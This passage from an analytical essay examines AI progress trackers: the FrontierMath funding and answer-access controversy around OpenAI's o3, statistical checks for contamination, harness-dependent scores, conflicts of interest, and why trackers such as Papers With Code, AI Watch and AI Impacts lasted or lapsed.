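Another concern was that OpenAI could have trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had made a "verbal agreement" not to. Commenters told him to get the agreement in writing. One of the mathematicians doubted that this would help, since outsiders had no obvious way to check.

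OpenAI could also have gained an advantage without breaking its promise not to train on the problems, by testing many versions of o3 and keeping the best, as developers could on Arena. If 20 versions can each solve 25% of problems like these and luck affects their scores independently, the best will score about 30% on 250 problems, five points above its true ability. OpenAI's Nat McAleese denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 "at all". The timing gives his denial some support, because Epoch AI had begun collecting problems only a few months before OpenAI presented o3.

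Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). He wanted OpenAI to disclose its arrangement with Epoch AI and how it had used the problems. Rute (2025), an AI researcher who mentioned his own conflicts of interest, took a milder view. He pointed out that people had trusted OpenAI and Google for years not to train directly on other math tests, and he expected the o3 result to more or less hold up. He was less sure that FrontierMath's reputation would recover.

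Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine but said that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before testing o3 on problems that OpenAI had not seen. He added that his team was still developing this held-out problem set, although Besiroglu's reply had read as if it already existed.

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI's own test gave it about 10%. This does not show that OpenAI cheated. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI had tested an earlier version in December and that the set of problems had changed since then. *Nobody's Perfect* adds that the December version used more computing power and that OpenAI may have run it with better supporting software. The test could not show whether access to the problems had helped o3, but it did show that Epoch AI was willing to publish a score that embarrassed its client.

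### What Epoch AI changed

Epoch AI promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding before they agreed to take part. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Our World in Data repeats the notice with its own chart, *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), so people who have never visited Epoch AI's site can see it too.

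The held-out questions allow a direct check. If a model does much better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest, something is wrong. How large the gap must be depends on the number of problems. For a model that solves a share p of both groups, with n₁ problems in one and n₂ in the other, the typical gap from chance alone is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n₁ + p(1 − p)/n₂)

If a model solves 25% of the problems, the gap between its scores on groups of 250 and 50 has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. The gap has to be about twice that, or 13 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation. Tier 4, a harder set that OpenAI also commissioned, originally had 50 problems, with 20 held out and two public. For a model that solved half of them, the gap would have to be about 29 points. Comparing scores on held-out questions can therefore reveal that a model has memorized the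 answers, but it would probably miss a modest advantage. OpenAI also has the 50 problems held out from the first set, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Sevilla acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores. He promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them.

Epoch AI kept this promise with FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in July 2026. No mathematician has solved these problems, so OpenAI cannot have the solutions in advance. A program called a verifier checks each proposed answer. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Epoch AI is the sole owner, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers. At launch, only OpenAI had done so. A buyer can check its models' attempts privately, so a developer that cannot afford access is still at a disadvantage.

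Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Outsiders could not have found most of these errors because they could not see the problems. If Epoch AI had published everything, readers might have caught the mistakes sooner, but developers could have trained on the answers.

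### Whether a sponsored tracker can be neutral

Money can influence a tracker without anyone asking for a favor. A researcher who hopes for another contract may describe a client's poor result gently, or choose to study something else. The prospect of a future job can have a similar effect. Besiroglu and three colleagues left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that makes data for training AI to automate work. Readers who can judge a published result still can't see which studies the staff decided not to pursue.

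Developers know how much compute they used and can test a model before its release. Their access to this data is the usual argument for taking their money, but it is only a good reason to work with them. Private access can also restrict what a tracker can publish. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that Epoch AI was considering tests of unreleased models but worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

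OpenAI mainly contributed money to FrontierMath, although it also gave technical advice. Epoch AI had approached several other possible funders first. A commenter on LessWrong estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch AI's total spending in 2024 was about $3 million. Without a sponsor, Epoch AI might not have built the benchmark.

Trackers could avoid some of this expense by relying on developers' own scores. Epoch AI found that most developers' scores from 2023 to 2025 on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, were close to its own and that systematic exaggeration was rare. Some of these developers are clients of Epoch AI, but it publishes its scores, so others can repeat the comparison.

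Even an honestly reported score depends on who chooses the test conditions. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize with OpenAI's harness and 62.7% with ARC Prize's own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's technical document for the model gave "barely any details" about an internal test of false statements and omitted even the number of questions. A tracker can test every model under the same published conditions, which a developer has less reason to do.

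The o3 test is evidence that a sponsored tracker can be neutral. But OpenAI's sponsorship of FrontierMath is hard to defend, because OpenAI also had most of the answers and could decide when the public learned of its role. A company can pay for a benchmark without having either of those privileges.

### Safeguards that readers can check

Epoch AI and the AI Index both publish information that helps outsiders judge their independence.

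| Safeguard | Epoch AI | AI Index | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published funders | Donors of $70,000 or more, nearly all with amounts, and larger clients without fees | Sponsors without amounts | How much income depends on each company |
| Editorial control | Considers whether it will have full control before accepting a commission | Describes itself as independent | The contracts |
| Open data | Free databases, but mostly private FrontierMath problems | Public data and charts to download | Errors in private data |
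| Stated conflicts | A notice beside FrontierMath scores, and a statement about shares | Committee members' employers | Whether a conflict changed a result |

Open data is the most useful of these safeguards, because readers can recalculate a figure without trusting the people who produced it. Editorial control is the hardest to check. For over a month, Epoch AI could not tell readers who had paid for its FrontierMath test, even though it was free to publish any model's score.

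Epoch AI discloses that its diversified investment portfolio includes AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that any gains would give it more to spend when its work matters most. The investments also give it a financial interest in the industry's success while it publishes estimates of chip sales and data center construction that investors may use. Its funding page doesn't list the companies or the size of the holdings. Epoch AI could reduce the conflict by publishing both and by not trading shortly before it releases new data.

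## Why some trackers lasted and others stopped

Money alone can't explain which trackers last. Meta closed Papers With Code even though it could have funded the site indefinitely, while an investor with a small budget has published a report on AI every year since 2018. Four more cases help test other explanations.

| Tracker | Start | Form | Upkeep | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 2014 | Surveys of AI researchers and a wiki | One researcher and two support staff | Survived, but some wiki pages are years out of date |
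| State of AI Report | 2018 | Yearly slide deck | One investor with temporary help | Survived |
| AI Watch | 2018 | Reports and dashboards on AI in the EU | European Commission staff | Lapsed |
| Our World in Data's AI charts | 2022 | Charts of other organizations' data | A team that downloads new data every few months | Survived, but some charts have stopped |

Paul Christiano and Katja Grace founded AI Impacts in 2014, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site. They planned a collection of articles on the future of AI that they would keep revising. The page on benchmark results in AI Impacts' wiki, *AI performance trends*, consists of two links, to Papers With Code and EFF's notebook. Grace last edited the page in February 2023, when the notebook was five years out of date.

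The survey has done better. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists surveys from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. The 2024 results were slow to appear. In July 2025, Grace told AlexChalk that they "should be out soon" (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025). In mid-April 2026, the newest post on the AI Impacts blog still described them as "coming soon". They have since been published, but the answers were probably well over a year old by then.

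Nathan Benaich publishes the State of AI Report through his investment firm, Air Street Capital. The 2025 edition had about 300 slides, according to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, and the ninth edition came out in 2026. For that edition, the firm advertised for a researcher to make charts, check facts and coordinate reviewers. The job was to last about 30 days and pay up to $3,000.

The European Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018. The *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* explains that the Commission and the EU's member states agreed on a plan that named AI Watch as the service to monitor the plan's progress. Staff followed research, investment, national policies and the use of AI. According to the Commission's *AI Watch* page, the project ended in 2022 and nobody has updated the dashboards' data since 2020. Its successor, the Scientific AI Hub, covers a wider range of research.

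Our World in Data, a nonprofit that publishes charts and articles on global problems, posted its first AI articles in December 2022. Its staff mostly rely on data from others. For *Notable AI models*, they downloaded Epoch AI's list on November 26, 2026, and planned another update for January 2027.

### Six explanations

With the six trackers already described, this makes ten cases. Five lasted and five stopped. The table compares six explanations with these outcomes. Some cases are unclear because a tracker only partly meets the condition or its owner hasn't published enough about it.

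| A tracker should last if | Right | Wrong | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has steady money | 7 | Papers With Code, AI Watch | AI Impacts |
| It depends on more than two people | 6 | Papers With Code, AI Watch, AI Impacts, State of AI Report | |
| It serves its host's main purpose | 7 | AI Watch, State of AI Report | AI Index |
| Each entry is cheap | 2 | Benenson's and Synnaeve's lists, EFF's notebook, AI Index, Epoch AI, AI Impacts | Papers With Code, AI Watch |
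| Its measure stays comparable over time | 3 | Benenson's and Synnaeve's lists, AI Index, State of AI Report | EFF's notebook, Papers With Code, AI Watch |
| A regular publication brings it press attention | 6 | AI Watch, Our World in Data | Epoch AI, AI Impacts |

### Money and people

In most cases, trackers with steady funding lasted and those without it stopped. Benenson and Synnaeve had no known funding for their lists, and EFF had a grant for preliminary work. Epoch AI and the AI Index have had long-term backers. But Meta and the European Commission, the richest owners, both stopped their trackers. They could spend their money on something else, so a wealthy owner kept a tracker going only as long as it wanted to.

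Money also seems to affect a tracker's size more than its lifespan. Benaich can publish a yearly report with one temporary researcher, while Epoch AI needs a staff to keep its databases current.

The State of AI Report and AI Impacts have lasted despite depending on one or two people, so such dependence does not seem to have been the main problem. AI Impacts lists 18 past contributors, including Christiano, but Grace is now its only researcher. Papers With Code, by contrast, had results from several thousand volunteers, but only Meta could keep the original site online.

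The AI Index shows why a tracker needs to replace the people who run it. Calvin LeGassick managed the first edition, Daniel Zhang was first author of the 2021 and 2022 editions, Nestor Maslej led the next three, and Sha Sajadieh edited the 2026 edition. All four original steering committee members were still serving in 2026, so each new editor could join an existing project.

Suppose that each person who can run a tracker has a 20% chance of leaving in any year. The chance that somebody is still running it after nine years depends heavily on whether the owner replaces people:

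- One person, never replaced: 0.8^9 ≈ 13%
- Three people, never replaced: 1 − (1 − 0.8^9)^3 ≈ 35%
- Three people, each replaced within a year: (1 − 0.2^3)^9 ≈ 93%

The last figure applies only if the tracker keeps going until all three people leave in the same year. Real departures are not independent, since a budget cut can remove a whole team at once. Still, adding two people helps much less than finding a successor each time someone leaves.

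Benaich and Grace have each stayed with their projects much longer than this example would suggest. Benaich can use his annual report to present himself to founders and other investors, and running AI Impacts is Grace's job. Benenson and Synnaeve had less to lose by stopping, because their lists were side projects for colleagues.

### The host's purpose

One possible explanation is that trackers last when they are central to their host's work. This fits Epoch AI, AI Impacts and Our World in Data. It also fits EFF, where tracking AI was peripheral to the main work of defending civil liberties. Papers With Code fits only after its sale, when it went from being its founders' main project to a small part of a company that earns its money from advertising.

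The State of AI Report fits this pattern less well, because Air Street Capital exists to invest in companies. But a widely read report can help an investor find companies and raise money, so Benaich has a business reason to continue. His interests may also affect which companies he covers. *The Year AI Went Industrial* notes that he acknowledges conflicts of interest without specifying them.

One useful way to explain why some trackers lasted is to compare what their owners would lose if updates stopped. Epoch AI would lose the work that its donors pay for, and Benaich would lose his yearly publicity. EFF and Meta could stop without much effect on the rest of their work. The AI Index is one of many projects at Stanford HAI, but without it the institute would lose a report that journalists and officials use every year.

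The end of AI Watch is harder to explain, because it had an official assignment and belonged to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, whose main job is to provide evidence for policy. The Commission says only that the Centre's AI research has since "broadened in scope". AI Watch was meant to monitor a 2018 plan, and that assignment probably mattered less once the Commission's priorities shifted to regulation.

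This still doesn't explain the dashboards, whose data stopped two years before the project ended. The European Commission's *AI uptake* page says the new hub builds on AI Watch's methods, so the Commission was still interested in monitoring AI. It seems to have kept the expertise but stopped maintaining the public record. AI Watch ran for four years, while the State of AI Report has reached its ninth edition, so here too a private tracker has outlasted a government one.

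Explaining a tracker's survival by its importance to its host also risks circular reasoning, because after any closure someone can say that the tracker must not have been important. To test the explanation fairly, someone would have to judge each tracker's importance before knowing whether it lasted.

### Cost, comparability and press attention

The work and money needed for each entry are the weakest explanation. Synnaeve's list lapsed even though adding a result took only one line of text. AI Impacts' survey has continued even though it takes much more work and money. For the 2023 survey, Grace and her colleagues wrote individually to researchers, sent reminders and paid participants. About 15% responded, so 2,778 responses required roughly 18,500 invitations.

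How much work a tracker takes overall may matter more. Benaich can leave out a topic when he runs short of time, and few readers will notice. Papers With Code had more than 9,000 leaderboards, and any new paper could make one out of date. Our World in Data's staff can reuse the same code each time they download Epoch AI's list, so one update can add hundreds of models.

Old data is more valuable when it can be compared with new data. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the survey has used almost identical questions every time, so readers can compare 2023 with 2016. The comparison isn't perfect, because the survey invited researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two. AI Impacts also left a six-year gap after the first survey, and nobody can fill it now by asking researchers what they expected in 2019. A gap in a leaderboard is easier to repair, because someone can find the missing results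 in old papers.

But other trackers stopped despite having comparable results. Synnaeve recorded error rates on the same speech tests for years, and Benenson's datasets didn't change either. The State of AI Report has lasted even though Benaich has to keep changing its contents. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that benchmarks meant to challenge models for years were approaching their limits within months. Epoch AI can partly avoid this problem because Ho and colleagues found a way to put old and new benchmarks on one scale.

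Regular publication is a better explanation. Readers notice when a yearly report is late, and its authors get a burst of attention when it appears. Benaich also makes predictions and grades them a year later, which gives people a reason to come back. Of the ten he graded in 2026, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. But irregular publications can attract a lot of attention too. According to Grace, the first AI Impacts survey was the 16th most discussed research paper of 2017.

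Papers With Code had a large audience but no yearly event. In a review of image classification methods, Byerly called it the "best known record" of the state of the art in deep learning. Researchers visited whenever they needed a score, but their visits brought little obvious benefit to Meta. EFF's notebook got press coverage at its launch but had no second edition to announce.

AI Watch is again an exception, since it published dated reports, including a 2022 edition of its review of national AI strategies. Our World in Data has no yearly AI report but has kept its main charts current. A publication date therefore helps most when a tracker's owner wants the attention and would be embarrassed to miss the date.

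### How far ten cases can go

No explanation gets every case right. Two explanations, steady money and the host's purpose, are right in seven of the nine cases where they make a clear prediction. A coin would do at least that well with probability

(36 + 9 + 1) / 2^9 ≈ 9%

The three numbers in brackets are the numbers of ways to get exactly seven, eight or nine predictions right. Among six independent explanations with no predictive value, the chance that at least one would get seven or more of nine right is about 43%. The six explanations here overlap and do not all make nine predictions, so this figure is only a rough warning that a good score could be due to chance.

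The overlap also makes the causes hard to separate. Epoch AI has steady money, a sizable staff and a mission that depends on its data. With only one of these, it might have stopped. Two charts on Our World in Data allow a closer comparison because they share a host but have different sources. The chart of notable models, from Epoch AI, had data from late November 2026. The *ImageNet* chart, from Papers With Code, had data from July 23, 2024, and no date for another update.

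The difference suggests that a surviving tracker's charts can go out of date when their source shuts down. But Our World in Data last downloaded the ImageNet data a year before Meta closed Papers With Code, so the closure cannot be the only reason that chart is out of date. Our World in Data may have decided the benchmark was no longer worth following.

EFF has not said why it ended its notebook, and Meta has not given a detailed reason for closing Papers With Code. The Commission's explanation is one sentence long. A frank account from any of the three could change several judgments in the table.

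The sample also leaves out trackers that people have forgotten. Two one-person trackers are easy to find because they succeeded, but most of the forgotten ones were probably small projects without a host, whose pages disappeared or never had many readers. Including them would likely strengthen the case that trackers need money and more than one or two people.

### What remains after a tracker stops

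When a tracker stops, other people may still use its data. Scores that Benenson collected for researchers in 2013 could pass through EFF's notebook into Papers With Code, which opened five years later.

| From | To | What others could reuse | What they lost or lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight earlier collections | EFF's notebook | Scores in vision, speech, games and language | Some of Benenson's datasets |
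| EFF's notebook | First AI Index | Technical results | Measurements for problems with no metric |
| EFF's notebook | Papers With Code | Scores, dates and links to papers | "Solved" labels and comparisons with people |
| Papers With Code | Epoch AI | Names of models to add to its list | New models after the site closed |
| Papers With Code | AI Index editions in the early 2020s | Benchmark scores for charts | Results that nobody had entered |
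| Papers With Code's archive | Newer leaderboard sites | Old results | The original site's volunteers and updates |

Eckersley and Nasser credited eight collections, including a history of chess programs and a comparison of reading tests. The losses began early, when their import program left results on at least six of Benenson's datasets out of the notebook. They listed these as "not yet imported" and still had not imported them when they stopped updating the notebook.

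Reusing the rest required a license that allowed copying, an export that programs could read, and an archive that outlived the original site.

Papers With Code's license, CC BY-SA, allows anyone to share and change the data if they credit the source and use the same license for their version. Papers With Code 2's *ImageNet* page and CodeSOTA, which shows more than 1,500 results on over 140 datasets, reuse the archive without needing Meta's permission.

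The AI Index would be harder for others to continue. If Stanford HAI stopped publishing it, outsiders could use the public data to start a new report, but they could not publish a revised edition of the old one under its license.

Archiving a tracker also doesn't keep it up to date. Someone still has to decide which new results to add, check them and pay for the website. A complete copy of Papers With Code from July 2025 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2026.

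### When many reports use one database

When several publications reuse the same source, a fact can look better confirmed than it is. The AI Index and Our World in Data both take data on models from Epoch AI. Benaich uses Epoch AI's estimate that reaching a fixed benchmark score has become 47% cheaper each quarter since 2023. The investment firm BOND charts Epoch AI's data too, and its *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the growth in training compute at 360% a year, or 4.6-fold.

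Five reports that all copied a figure from the same database would give a reader no more evidence than one. If the database had a 10% chance of getting the figure wrong, all five would be wrong in one case out of ten. They would all be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases if each had an independent 10% chance of error.

Kaplan said that public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high. If Epoch AI corrected its estimates in December 2026, Our World in Data would pick up the changes in January, assuming it kept to its schedule. The AI Index would still have the old numbers until its next edition, and BOND's 2025 slides would never change.

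Our World in Data reduces the risk by marking which compute figures came from developers and which Epoch AI estimated. It labels the few models with no recorded method as estimates. Readers can see which points on the chart are most likely to change without opening Epoch AI's database.

A second danger is that Epoch AI might stop updating the database. Epoch AI depends on one donor for almost all its donations, and several other trackers rely on Epoch AI. The existing data would still be available for download but would not include new models. AI Impacts' page on performance trends already has this problem on a small scale, since both trackers it links to have lapsed.

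Report authors can prepare for this by keeping dated copies and using a second source where one exists. Some of Our World in Data's AI charts use sources other than Epoch AI. For example, *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* uses a 2026 Microsoft report. Microsoft sells AI, so readers should consider its interests.

### Signs that a tracker is lapsing

A tracker usually becomes unreliable before its owner announces its end. The signs below are easy to check, but each can be a false alarm.

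| Sign | Example | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The newest entry is much older than usual | EFF's notebook, with nothing after August 2017 | AI Impacts' blog, which had no posts for ten months and then resumed |
| The next update is overdue or has no date | Our World in Data's ImageNet chart | The AI Index, which skipped 2020 and returned in March 2021 |
| Nobody answers corrections | NLP-progress, where five proposed changes went unaccepted in a year | A small team that is busy finishing a new edition |
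| One person does the work and has no successor | Synnaeve's list | The State of AI Report |
| The owner changes or takes on a new mission | Papers With Code after Meta bought it | The AI Index, which became part of Stanford HAI |
| The tracker's own sources have stopped | AI Impacts' page on performance trends | An article from Our World in Data, whose staff replaced a chart in 2024 when its source stopped updating |

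The date of the newest data is a better guide to how current a tracker is than other dates on its page, which can be misleading. The Commission edited its AI Watch page in May 2026, but the dashboards still had data from 2020. Our World in Data's chart of notable models has data from November 2026, but its "last updated" label still gives March 12, 2025. An older copy of EFF's page describes the notebook in the present tense, as a project that "tracks progress".

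How long a silence should worry a reader depends on how often the owner normally adds something. If entries arrive at random at an average of λ a month, the chance of seeing none for t months is

P = e^(−λt)

If a list normally gains two entries a month, there is about a 0.2% chance that it will go three months without a new one. If it gains one every four months, the chance is 47%, so a reader would need to wait longer before concluding that the list has stopped. This calculation doesn't work for yearly reports, because their entries arrive together on a planned date.

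Even a very unlikely gap between posts shows only that a project's pace of posting has changed, so the project may still be active. The AI Impacts blog had at least 11 posts in 2024, then none between December 16, 2024, and October 31, 2025. At the earlier pace, a gap that long would have had less than a one in 10,000 chance. A reader who checked the blog in September 2025 could reasonably have concluded that AI Impacts had stopped, but Grace was still preparing the results of its latest survey.
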